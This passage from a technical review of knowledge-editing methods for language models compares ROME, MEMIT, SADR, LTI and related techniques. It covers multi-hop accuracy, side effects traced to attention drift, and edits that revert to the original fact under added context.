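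Results also vary greatly between implementations. On the corrected version of MQuAKE, the CaKE study reports a multi-hop accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct of 8.8% with ROME and 63.1% with CaKE. For Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues report 39.0% with ROME, 35.4% with CaKE and 46.2% with MCircKE. The 30-point difference for ROME is larger than most of the gains that either study attributes to its method, so ablations within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

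On this evidence, multi-step questions require changes in deeper layers, but not necessarily in attention heads. IFMET, ACE and CaKE all improved accuracy on these questions by changing only MLPs. To show that editing attention heads also helps, an experiment would have to compare training only a circuit's MLPs with training the same MLPs and the circuit's heads, at equal single-step accuracy. It should also measure relation specificity. The main results for these three methods don't include that measure, so their edits could improve multi-step accuracy while also changing more of the subject's other facts.

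### When the model writes out the steps

Most of the tests so far require an immediate answer, although current models often reason in writing before they answer. Ye and colleagues put multi-step questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages, with no instruction to reason. Another model graded the replies from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. ROME scored 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B and 55.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the unedited models scored below 7. In a sample of correct replies from the edited Qwen model, 81% worked through the steps in order.

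Writing out the steps can get around the layer-order problem. Once the model has written "The centerpiece was the Eiffel Tower", the tower's name is part of the text, and an early-layer edit can take effect as it would in a direct question. These chat tests do not show how well this works, because Ye and colleagues define their questions so that the edited fact comes first. Results from GPT-J give a rough indication for questions where the edited fact comes last. With example answers that wrote out each step, PMET's accuracy on those questions rose from 6.5% to 11.9%, still far below the 33.4% that IFMET reached without written steps. GPT-J has little ability to reason in writing, so the gain could be much larger in a current model.

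## How MLP edits disturb attention and spoil unrelated answers

An edit that changes only MLP weights can still change where attention heads look, because heads compute their attention weights from the residual stream, which MLP layers write to. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the worst side effects of editing to these changes in attention. After ROME edits GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, the model may also give New York as the tower's color. It may even say the Louvre is in New York if the prompt mentions the tower first.

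### Damage that appears when the prompt names the edited subject

Wang and colleagues made 1,683 edits, one at a time, drawn equally from CounterFact and a WikiData set of false facts. They used GPT-4 to discard test questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. For example, an edit that makes a German chemist Canadian could also change his birthplace, but it should not change his gender. The scores below show how often GPT-J still ranked the right answer above the edit's new object.

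| GPT-J | Neighborhood | Other relations of the subject | Distracting neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| ROME | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| MEMIT | 81.4 | 25.8 | 38.0 |
| PMET | 81.5 | 27.7 | 39.8 |

The usual neighborhood test shows almost no damage. But on questions about other relations, the ROME-edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the right answer 3.3%. When the edited sentence came before a question about a different subject, the model gave the new object an average of 24.9% and the right answer 10.5%. Wang and colleagues call this specificity failure.

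The failure also occurs with methods that don't locate a fact before editing it. On other relations, GPT-J scored 25.2 after edits with WISE and 24.5 with MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes. Edits can also damage answers to unrelated questions. PMET edits left GPT-NeoX's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning almost unchanged, at 77.1%, but putting the edited sentence before the questions lowered it to 64.7%. The unedited model scored 76.5% with the same sentence.

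### Tracing the wrong answers to attention

To find where the error enters, Wang and colleagues reversed causal tracing. They ran the edited model on the distracting prompts, saved its internal outputs, and copied some of them into the unedited model. Copying the outputs of six adjacent MLPs near the edited layer lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 percentage points. Copying six layers of attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74 points, with the largest effect at the final token in the middle-to-upper layers. The full edit lowered it by 5.26 points. The two effects add up to more than the total, probably because they are successive stages of one path, in which the MLP writes the new information and the heads then carry it to the final token.

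This experiment does not show whether the heads attended more to the edited subject or copied a changed vector with the same attention as before. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the attention weights themselves. For each test prompt, they measured how far the final token's attention pattern had moved:

$$\text{drift} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A_{\ell,h}^{\text{before}}\,\|\,A_{\ell,h}^{\text{after}}\big)$$

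Here $A_{\ell,h}$ is the set of weights that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ assigns to the earlier tokens. Prompts with more drift tended to give the new object a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.49 on distracting prompts and 0.62 on other relations. Narrower measures helped to show which part of the drift mattered:

| Change in the final token's attention | Distracting prompts | Other relations |
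|---|---|---|
| Whole pattern, all heads | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| To the last subject token, most changed head in each layer | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| To the last subject token, all heads added up | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| To all other tokens, most changed head in each layer | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the main trigger is a few heads attending far too much to the edited subject. Results on the distracting prompts support this, since the change in the most changed heads predicted the error better than the total change across all heads. On other relations, the gap between these two predictors was only 0.03, and drift in the whole attention pattern predicted the error better than either.

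The best evidence that attention drift causes errors is that undoing the drift reduces them. Wang and colleagues replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the unedited model's and changed nothing else. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the new object by 54% on distracting prompts and 90% on other relations. It also raised the probability of the right answer on distracting prompts by 29%. A rise of that size would take the edited model's average from 10.5% to about 13.4%, close to the unedited model's 13.8%.

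The reported 739% rise on other relations is harder to interpret. A rise of that size from the average of 3.3% would give about 28%, far above the unedited model's 8.8%, so the 739% figure may come from a different set of prompts.

They also restored only one number in each head, the attention score from the final token to the last subject token. This worked almost as well as restoring the whole pattern, which suggests that the problem comes from attention on the edited subject rather than some general disturbance. The experiment resembles the one proposed earlier for testing whether edits depend on drift, but it covers only questions whose answers should stay the same.

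### How one higher score takes attention from another subject

A head turns its scores $s_j$ into attention weights with the softmax function:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose that in the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in", an attention head at the final token gives "Tower" a score of 1, "Museum" a score of 2, and a single remaining token 0. An edit to the tower then raises the score of "Tower" to 3.

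| | Tower | Museum | Remaining token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight before the edit | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Score after the edit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight after the edit | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The museum's score has not changed, but its weight drops by more than half because the weights must add up to one. If the vector at "Museum" supplies one unit of Paris and the vector at "Tower" supplies one unit of New York, the head's output changes from 0.67 of Paris and 0.24 of New York to 0.26 of Paris and 0.71 of New York. The model still has the right information about the Louvre, but the head passes on much less of it.

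The edited vector's content can also cause this wrong answer without any drift. Suppose the scores stay the same, but the edited vector at "Tower" supplies five units of New York. The head then delivers 1.2 of New York, more than the 0.67 of Paris. If the scores drift as well, New York reaches 3.5, and restoring the old attention weights only brings it back to 1.2. In this example, restoring attention corrects the answer only if the vector supplies less than about 2.7 units of New York. The experiment with restored attention therefore suggests that drift causes much of the damage on distracting prompts, though the vector's content matters too.

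The attention score for "Tower" depends partly on the tower's vector, so it can rise when ROME's search changes that vector. If the search makes "New York" more probable by increasing attention to "Tower", Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut.

To test how much ROME relies on the shortcut, they repeated 100 edits to GPT-2 XL while blocking gradients through the attention weights. The search could still optimize what heads copied from the subject, but not how much they attended to it. The new object's probability ended up either very high or very low. They divided the facts into two roughly equal groups at a threshold of 95%.

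| Facts | Search | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Distracting neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% with gradients blocked | ordinary ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | gradients blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Below 95% with gradients blocked | ordinary ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| | gradients blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

Blocking the shortcut greatly reduced the side effects for both groups, though the unedited model scored about 55 on the same distracting prompts. Ordinary ROME caused the most drift for the facts that were hardest to edit without the shortcut, with a correlation of 0.75. But about half of the edits worked well without the shortcut, which counts against the general claim by Holmov and colleagues that edits succeed through overattention. The test is not conclusive on that point, because the new vector can still draw more attention as a by-product even when gradients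 are blocked.

### Limiting drift during the search

Wang and colleagues propose Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which adds a penalty to the search for the new value. The penalty discourages values that would distort attention patterns. ROME still rewrites one MLP matrix and leaves the weights in the attention modules unchanged.

At each step of the search, SADR checks how much attention the final token pays to the last subject token. It selects a head if this weight exceeds the highest weight that any head in the same layer gave that token before the edit. For the selected heads $H_\ell$, it penalizes the distance between the old attention pattern and the one that the trial vector $z$ produces:

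$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h \in H_\ell} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A_{\ell,h}^{\text{before}}\,\|\,A_{\ell,h}^{z}\big)$$

The sum over $j$ covers the random prefixes that ROME already uses. The search minimizes ROME's usual loss plus $\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose three heads in a layer originally gave "Tower" weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.10, so the limit for the layer is 0.45. A trial vector raises them to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50. SADR does not restrain the first head, because 0.40 is still below the limit, but it restrains the other two. If each head divides its attention between "Tower" and one other token, the penalty is 0.05 for the head that went from 0.45 to 0.60 and 0.37 for the head that went from 0.10 to 0.50. The penalty therefore falls mostly on heads whose attention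 has changed drastically. Restraining every head instead gave worse edit success and specificity.

The table shows scores without and with SADR.

| Model | Editor | Paraphrase | Other relations | Distracting neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.6 → 96.4 | 11.9 → 27.8 | 30.4 → 49.4 |
| | MEMIT | 95.5 → 93.2 | 25.8 → 34.7 | 38.0 → 47.4 |
| | PMET | 92.7 → 89.1 | 27.7 → 33.3 | 39.8 → 47.5 |
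| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 99.5 → 96.9 | 29.4 → 47.7 | 52.2 → 58.5 |
| | MEMIT | 99.5 → 98.9 | 17.4 → 35.4 | 30.6 → 45.6 |
| | PMET | 99.4 → 97.0 | 19.8 → 34.7 | 32.1 → 51.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | ROME | 98.8 → 96.1 | 15.1 → 34.9 | 8.8 → 35.0 |
| | MEMIT | 90.5 → 89.2 | 35.2 → 45.5 | 16.2 → 18.5 |
| | PMET | 95.2 → 93.1 | 12.3 → 24.9 | 7.4 → 11.6 |

SADR improved both specificity scores in every case, but none of the edited models came close to its unedited score on other relations. For ROME in GPT-J, SADR recovered about 60% of the loss on distracting prompts but only 23% of the loss on other relations. One likely reason is that heads must read the tower's vector to answer a question about its color, so even normal attention picks up the vector's strong signal for New York. The penalty also applies only to the edit prompt, so attention may still drift when the question asks about something else.

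Efficacy fell by at most 0.3 points, except for MEMIT in GPT-NeoX, where it fell by 2.5. Paraphrase scores fell by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Probabilities fell more. With ROME, the new object's average probability on paraphrases fell from 77% to 54% in GPT-J and from 64% to 47% in Llama-3-8B.

The versions with and without SADR sometimes differed in more than the penalty. Most SADR runs used 80 search steps where the original method used 20, and the run for MEMIT in GPT-J also halved the learning rate. Ye and colleagues found that a lower learning rate can protect other relations by itself. For ROME in GPT-J, Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of steps and the weight of the "is a" term, and SADR still gave a better trade-off between edit success and specificity. But their lowest learning rate was 0.05, five times the rate that worked well for Ye and colleagues with MEMIT.

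### Whether drift or an excessive edit is the underlying problem

Drift could result from an edit vector that is too large. Attention modules rescale their input, so a vector's length alone does not raise a head's score. But a large enough edit still makes up most of the rescaled vector and largely determines the key that heads respond to.

Wang and colleagues checked the oversized-edit account by correlating the new object's probability with the length of the edited vector and with its distance from the original. Both correlations were 0.01 on distracting prompts and 0.31 on other relations, well below those for drift. These results are weaker evidence against the account than they seem, because if nearly all ROME edits are too large, differences in size may not predict much even if size makes the failure possible. Drift also occurs closer to the answer in the model's computation, so it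 should correlate better with the answer even if edit size causes the drift.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the search goes too far. After edits with a batch version of ROME, GPT-2 XL gave edited facts an average probability of 98%, compared with 39% for facts it had learned in training. Stopping the search as soon as the new object became the top answer lowered the average for edited facts to 47%. The paper also reports that after 10,000 sequential MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the outputs of the five edited layers had grown to make up 85% of the combined length of all module outputs. That buildup cannot explain the failures in GPT-J, which appear after one edit, but a search that goes too far could. The paper does not report results on other relations or distracting prompts,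 so it is unclear how much stopping early would help there.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested an explanation of this kind more directly in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. They attribute the failures to overfitting, in which the search finds an edit that makes the model produce the new object whenever the subject appears. In one example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the model then answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On such multi-step questions, editing GPT-J with ROME raised the average probability of the new object from 0.3% to 41%.

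Their remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model as a guide by giving it the new fact in the prompt. LTI penalizes the search if the edited model's subject vector in a later layer, or its final word probabilities, differ too much from those of the guide. It has no attention term, yet its results for ROME in GPT-J are remarkably similar to SADR's, on similar but not identical tests:

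| Test | Remedy | Unedited | ROME | ROME with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other relations | SADR | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| | LTI | 80.4 | 6.8 | 28.4 |
| Distracting neighborhood | SADR | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| | LTI | 64.8 | 32.6 | 49.7 |
| Paraphrase | SADR | 17.7 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| | LTI | 15.5 | 99.3 | 96.3 |

Without the penalty on word probabilities, LTI did little better than ordinary ROME. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the search from making the new object too probable, and SADR may work partly for the same reason. LTI could also reduce drift indirectly, so overfitting and drift are compatible explanations. Overfitting could lead the search to produce a harmful vector, which then spoils an answer about the Louvre by causing drift.

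Limiting the size of an edit does not seem to prevent overfitting without weakening the edit. When Zhang and colleagues capped the weight changes in fine-tuning, a tight cap reduced overfitting but left the edits weak on paraphrases, and a looser cap brought the overfitting back. Training MEMIT on extra paraphrases worsened the side effects, while training it on other facts about the same subject reduced them.

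Edits may also spoil answers about a subject's other relations for a reason that doesn't involve attention. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that the vector at the subject encodes its attributes in overlapping directions, so changing the tower's location also disturbs its color and architect. Their method, DiKE, trains a small network to split this vector into a part related to the edited relation and a part related to everything else, then changes the first part while keeping the second as stable as possible. On their own benchmark, GPT-J's score for other relations fell from 87.6 to 50.3 with ROME, 59.7 with MEMIT and 71.3 with DiKE. DiKE's paraphrase score on CounterFact was 96.1, slightly above MEMIT's 95.2.

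Entanglement is consistent with SADR's modest gains on other relations, where heads must read the edited vector to answer. It explains the distracting prompts poorly, because the Louvre has its own vector, and a head that attended to it properly would be unlikely to produce New York. Drift is therefore best supported as an explanation for errors about a different subject, while errors about the same subject probably also come from the edit's changes to the vector itself.

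Moving the edit to attention does not reliably protect other relations either. Cao and colleagues used RippleEdits to test MEGA, which steers attention while the model runs. MEGA scored higher than ROME on relation specificity in GPT-2 XL (0.32 versus 0.27) but lower in LLaMA-2-7B (0.33 versus 0.53).

### When the context draws attention away from the edit

Attention can also undermine an edit in the opposite way, by favoring words associated with the original object. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give the example of an edit that makes Tim Cook an employee of Amazon. If the prompt first mentions the iPhone, the model may go back to answering "Apple".

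In one experiment, researchers made 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted an edit as successful only if the generated text contained the new object and never the original one. The success rate was 90.9% without context, 72.7% after a sentence containing a word related to the original object, and 46.4% after a sentence containing the original object itself. The related word received more attention than any other word in the context far more often than chance would predict. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also links the return of original answers to particular attention heads in later layers.

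Park and colleagues reduced the problem without constraining attention. Their method, CoRE, runs the search with contexts that mention the subject and both objects, and penalizes differences between the hidden vectors these contexts produce. Success rose to 83.1% after related words and 55.4% after the original object. After the edits, words related to the original object received the most attention less often, and words related to the new object received it more often. As with LTI, constraining vectors seems to have been enough to improve behavior that depends on attention.

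This opposite failure suggests a possible drawback of SADR. Limiting attention to the edited subject protects answers about the Louvre, but it could make the edit easier to override when the context favors Paris. The lower probabilities on paraphrases also suggest this. Wang and colleagues' distracting sentences all repeat the new fact, so they do not test this risk.

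## Whether the original fact can still be recovered after an edit

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York can pass the standard tests and still answer "Paris" when the prompt mentions Paris first. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing. An edit is superficial if the model gives the new object $o^*$ for an ordinary prompt $x$ but returns to the original object $o$ when some text $a$ comes before it:

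$$f(x) = o^*, \qquad f(a + x) = o$$

The return of "Paris" has three plausible explanations. Attention heads, which ROME and MEMIT do not edit, may store the link between the tower and Paris in their own weights. MLPs in other layers may still write "Paris" at the last subject token. Or the added text may change the key at that token so much that the edited matrix produces almost the same output as before the edit.

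### How often edited models return to the original object

Xie and colleagues started with CounterFact and zsRE facts that the unedited model answered correctly. They prefixed each prompt with a Wikipedia summary of the original object, that object's name repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They edited the facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and kept the cases in which the edited model gave the original object again, 1,011 from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE.

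They then tested seven editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how often Llama-3 gave the original object on the CounterFact cases. Without the added text, efficacy was at least 94.9% for every method.

| Method | After a summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
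| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

The test set contains only facts that had already reverted at least once, so these figures do not estimate how often edits revert in general. This selection should also make ROME, MEMIT and MEND look worse than the other methods, but PMET and AlphaEdit reverted more often than all three after summaries and repetition.

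A more basic problem is that all the added texts name or describe the original object, so a model could copy "Paris" from the prompt without having kept any fact about the tower. A useful control would put "Tokyo" in the same position. If the edited model then answered "Tokyo" as often as it had answered "Paris", copying would explain the result. Copying probably doesn't explain everything, because MEMIT edits also failed more often after words that were only related to the original object, such as "iPhone" for Apple.

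### What happens inside the model when an edit reverts

Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text, then copied vectors one at a time from the first run into the second to find where the text has its effect. Copying vectors from earlier layers at the last subject token lowered the probability of the new object but did not put the original object ahead. Copying vectors from later layers at the final token did put the original object ahead, which is expected because the model produces its answer there.

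The logit lens showed that the added text made the new object less probable at the last subject token in roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama-3. The original object still ranked below the new one in the earlier layers, though the logit lens is less reliable there. The added text therefore seems to weaken the edit at the subject without strengthening the old fact, which fits a change in the key.

The original object became more prominent at the final token, where a few late attention modules sharply raised its probability, though MLPs lowered it. When the experimenters zeroed important attention modules, such as the one in layer 27 of Llama-3, copying the late vectors no longer put the original object ahead.

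They then scored individual heads by decoding what each one writes at the final token:

$$\text{score}(h) = P_{\text{logit lens}}(o \mid W_h x_h)$$

Here $x_h$ is the information that head $h$ has gathered from earlier tokens, and $W_h$ is its output matrix. A score of 0.3 means that the head's output, decoded on its own, gives "Paris" a probability of 30%. The table shows the average probabilities of both objects before and after the experimenters removed all heads scoring above 0.1.

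| Model | Editor | Original object | New object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| | MEMIT | 56.9 → 37.4 | 15.7 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| | MEMIT | 57.5 → 32.4 | 12.2 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| | MEMIT | 55.0 → 37.3 | 13.8 → 22.2 |

These heads contribute to the reversion, but the original object kept the higher average probability in every row, so other components must support it too. The result also doesn't show where the heads get the original object, because removing heads that promote "Paris" should make "Paris" less likely whether they recalled it from their weights or copied it from the prompt.

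Xie and colleagues looked for the fact in the heads' weights with singular value decomposition, which splits a head's output into fixed directions $u_i$ with coefficients that depend on the prompt:

$$W_h x_h = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\, v_i^T x_h$$

One test was to decode the weighted sum of the 5% of directions that contributed most to the original object. In Llama-3 after ROME edits, the original object was among the top five decoded words in 6% to 64% of cases, depending on the attention head. The new object was among them in at most about 6% of cases. Removing the most influential 10% of directions while the model ran lowered the original object's probability by 8 to 13 percentage points across the three models and raised the new object's by 5 to 8.

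They conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge, but the selection procedure would give a similar result for a head that only copies from the prompt. Suppose one direction in a head writes "Paris" and another writes "London". If the prompt begins with "Paris", the head might use them with coefficients of 3 and 0.1. The procedure would then select the first direction, which decodes to "Paris", even if the head's weights store nothing about the Eiffel Tower.

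The same analysis, applied to unlearning, partly avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 50 well-known subjects, one at a time. They collected 50 questions that the model normally refused to answer but answered correctly when adversarial text followed the question. This text did not have to name the answer, although it was specific to each question and might have hinted at it. Late heads again promoted the original answer. Removing 5% of the directions in those heads lowered the answer's average probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing 10% lowered it to 29.0%.

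### Recovery when the added input cannot contain the answer

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered original answers with MEMENTO, a method that places the same learned input before every question. One short input can't contain the answers to 1,000 facts it wasn't trained on, so the recovered answers are much less likely to have been copied from it. They tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five editing methods. On average, the edited model's top word matched the unedited model's for 80% of the held-out facts, compared with 73% for the shared mask that Holmov and colleagues had used to reverse edits.

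To see how recovery works, they measured the edit's contribution in models edited with MEMIT. At each edited layer, this is the length of what the weight change $\Delta$ adds for the key $k$ at the last subject token:

$$\text{edit contribution} = \|\Delta k\|$$

The edit's contribution, summed over the edited layers, fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama-3 when the input was added. The weights were the same in both cases, so the key must have changed. In the two-dimensional ROME example, the edit adds $(-1,2)$ for the key $(1,0)$, a contribution of length 2.24. If added input moves the key to $(0.2, 0.98)$, the edit adds only $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which has length 0.45. This is an 80% drop with the same matrix.

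The contribution also shrank by a comparable amount for facts that the method failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough to bring the original answer back. In the logit lens, the original answer regained support in the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model. Baser and colleagues note that these measurements do not establish a causal mechanism.

Without the added input, the edited and unedited models' vectors at the final token in the last layer had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in GPT-2 XL, 0.68 in GPT-J and 0.66 in Llama-3. When both models received the input, the similarity rose to about 0.99 in all three. If the two models behave almost identically with the added input, another possible reason for some of the failures is that the input changes the unedited model's answer too. Checking the unedited model's answer in each failed case would test this.

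The input also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. Part of the recovery may therefore come from better recall in general rather than from undoing the edit.

### Reversing chosen edits in the weights

Deleting the largest singular components of an edited matrix, as Youssef and colleagues did, removes wanted and unwanted edits alike. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only some of them. Their method keeps the large components but multiplies each entry of their singular vectors by a trainable gate between 0 and 1:

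$$W_{\text{reversed}} = W_{\text{rest}} + (U \odot G_u)\,\Sigma\,(V \odot G_v)^T$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the largest components, and $W_{\text{rest}}$ contains the others. The method also rescales each gated vector to its original length. The gates are trained using the edited model with its largest components deleted as an approximate target, so the unedited model is not needed. A penalty limits changes at tokens other than the last subject token.

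In one test, they made 100 CounterFact edits and reversed 50 of them together. The middle column shows how often the next word for those 50 facts matched the unedited model's, before and after reversal. The last column shows how often the next word for the other 50 facts still matched the edited model's.

| Editor and model | Reversed facts | Other edits kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 21 → 96 | 74 |
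| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 28 → 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 47 → 82 | 84 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 21 → 59 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 33 → 84 | 84 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 26 → 50 | 57 |

The edits can therefore be partly separated within the matrix. The approximate target limits the results, since it matched the unedited model for only 61% of the MEMIT edits in Llama-3. Reversal also worked on wordings the gates had not seen in training. On the original editing prompts in Mistral-7B, the KL divergence from the unedited model fell from 7.2 to 1.4 when ROME edits were reversed.

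The method never uses the unedited model, so these results show that the edited model still contains information about the original answers. They don't show that the gates remove an edit and uncover the old association. A second edit can look much like the removal of the first. When Jiang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write the target's answers back into the model after ROME edits, the result matched the unedited model for 85% of the chosen facts in GPT-2 XL and 76% in Llama-3.

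Later changes to a model can also partly restore an erased fact by accident, according to *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026). After the experimenters erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, erasing two unrelated concepts lowered the loss on that fact from 8.91 to 4.85. This corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.01% to 0.8%, which is far too small to restore the answer. The probability was 95% before any erasure.

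### Models that accept both answers

An original answer can persist even when the model no longer produces it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. Once a model had learned a fact, they replaced the answer in all of that fact's training sentences and continued training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they tended to accept both the old and the new answers.

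A general tendency to agree probably doesn't explain this, because the models also had to reject wrong answers in the verification tests. Davidson and colleagues point out that the new training sentences never said the old answer was false. A question that names the old cure also gives the model a different cue from one that names only the disease. Training on the new answer may leave the association from the old cure to the disease intact, just as ROME leaves the answers to reversed questions unchanged.

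A test for a similar effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models used weekly music charts. The models were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. This is a looser parallel, because confusing two dates would produce the same errors even if no update had failed.

The breadth of the training may affect how well a new fact displaces an old one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether implanted facts survive direct challenges, carry over to related questions and resemble genuine knowledge in the model's internal vectors. Mechanistic editing did poorly on these tests. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, although facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. Varied documents should cover more of the ways a model can retrieve a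 fact, but training on them can also change many more weights than ROME does.

### Which explanation the evidence favors

Storage in attention weights is the least supported explanation for why the original object returns. Some heads contain associations such as Korean–Seoul, and late heads promote the original object when an edit reverts. But the prompts in the editing tests already contained that object, so the heads could have copied it. A more informative test would check whether the same heads promote the original object with MEMENTO's shared input, which does not name it.

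The case that other MLP layers supply the original fact is stronger. Holmov and colleagues reversed most edits with a mask that only deletes weights from the edited matrix, usually 10% or fewer. One mask shared by many facts can't supply the original answers, so they must come from the weights that remain, possibly in other MLP layers. Edits to one layer are also generally easier to reverse than edits to several. Jiang and colleagues suggest that editing several layers spreads the edit's signal, but editing more layers also leaves fewer unedited MLPs that could supply the original fact. The relearning tests offer some further support, since original answers returned more often after edits to components chosen by causal tracing than after edits to the lookup MLPs.

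The best explanation for why an edit loses its effect is that the prompt produces a key the edit doesn't cover. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the key at the subject was to the edited key in LLaMA-2, on a scale where the edited key itself scores 1. When they rephrased the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", similarity generally fell below 0.4. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

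Suppose an edit supplies ten units of New York at full strength, while other layers supply four units of Paris. If the prompt's key has a similarity of 0.9 to the edited key, the edit supplies nine units and the model answers New York. At 0.2, it supplies only two, and the model answers Paris. To correct this, Yan and colleagues trained an adapter that brings different forms of a subject closer to one key. It raised success on their robustness tests by up to 66 percentage points, which is good evidence that many failures occur because the edit doesn't cover the prompt's key. They argue that editing adds a new value to the old knowledge instead of replacing it. This is true of the matrix as a whole, but ROME does replace the matrix's output for the exact key it edits.

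Uncovered keys are only a partial explanation, because MEMENTO sometimes failed even when the edit's contribution had shrunk. They also don't explain which part of the model supplies the original answer.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten concepts each. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five adjacent layers, and measured how much closer the model's predictions came to the original ones. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

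Restoring the MLP output matrices, which hold the values, gave scores below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring attention outputs gave scores above 0.3 from the middle layers and above 0.4 from deeper ones. Restoring the MLP keys in the last two or three layers gave scores of at least 0.8. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge but leaves the stored values almost intact.

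However, the comparison is uneven. The restored keys and attention outputs came from the original model while it was processing the question, so unlike the restored matrices, they could carry parts of the answer. Restoring the values in every layer at once would also be a fairer test than restoring five layers at a time.

An experimenter could avoid importing the answer in tests of factual edits by changing only the edited model. The test would use cases in which the model returns to "Paris" even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. The last column covers the explanation that the edited matrix's old weights supply "Paris".

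| Change while the model runs | Attention weights hold the fact | Other MLPs hold the fact | The edit missed the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the key at "Tower" with the edited key | Paris | Paris | New York |
| Remove "Paris" from what the other MLPs write at "Tower" | Paris | not Paris | Paris |
| Remove "Paris" from the whole vector at "Tower", keeping the tower's identity | Paris | not Paris | not Paris |

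The last two changes require a reliable way to remove a location without disturbing the information that identifies the tower. As controls, one could check that the model still names the tower's architect and that removing an unrelated city has no effect. More than one explanation can also be true. If restoring the edited key brings back New York, but removing "Paris" from the other MLPs also eliminates the original answer, then the edit lost its effect because the key had changed, and the other MLPs supplied the original fact.
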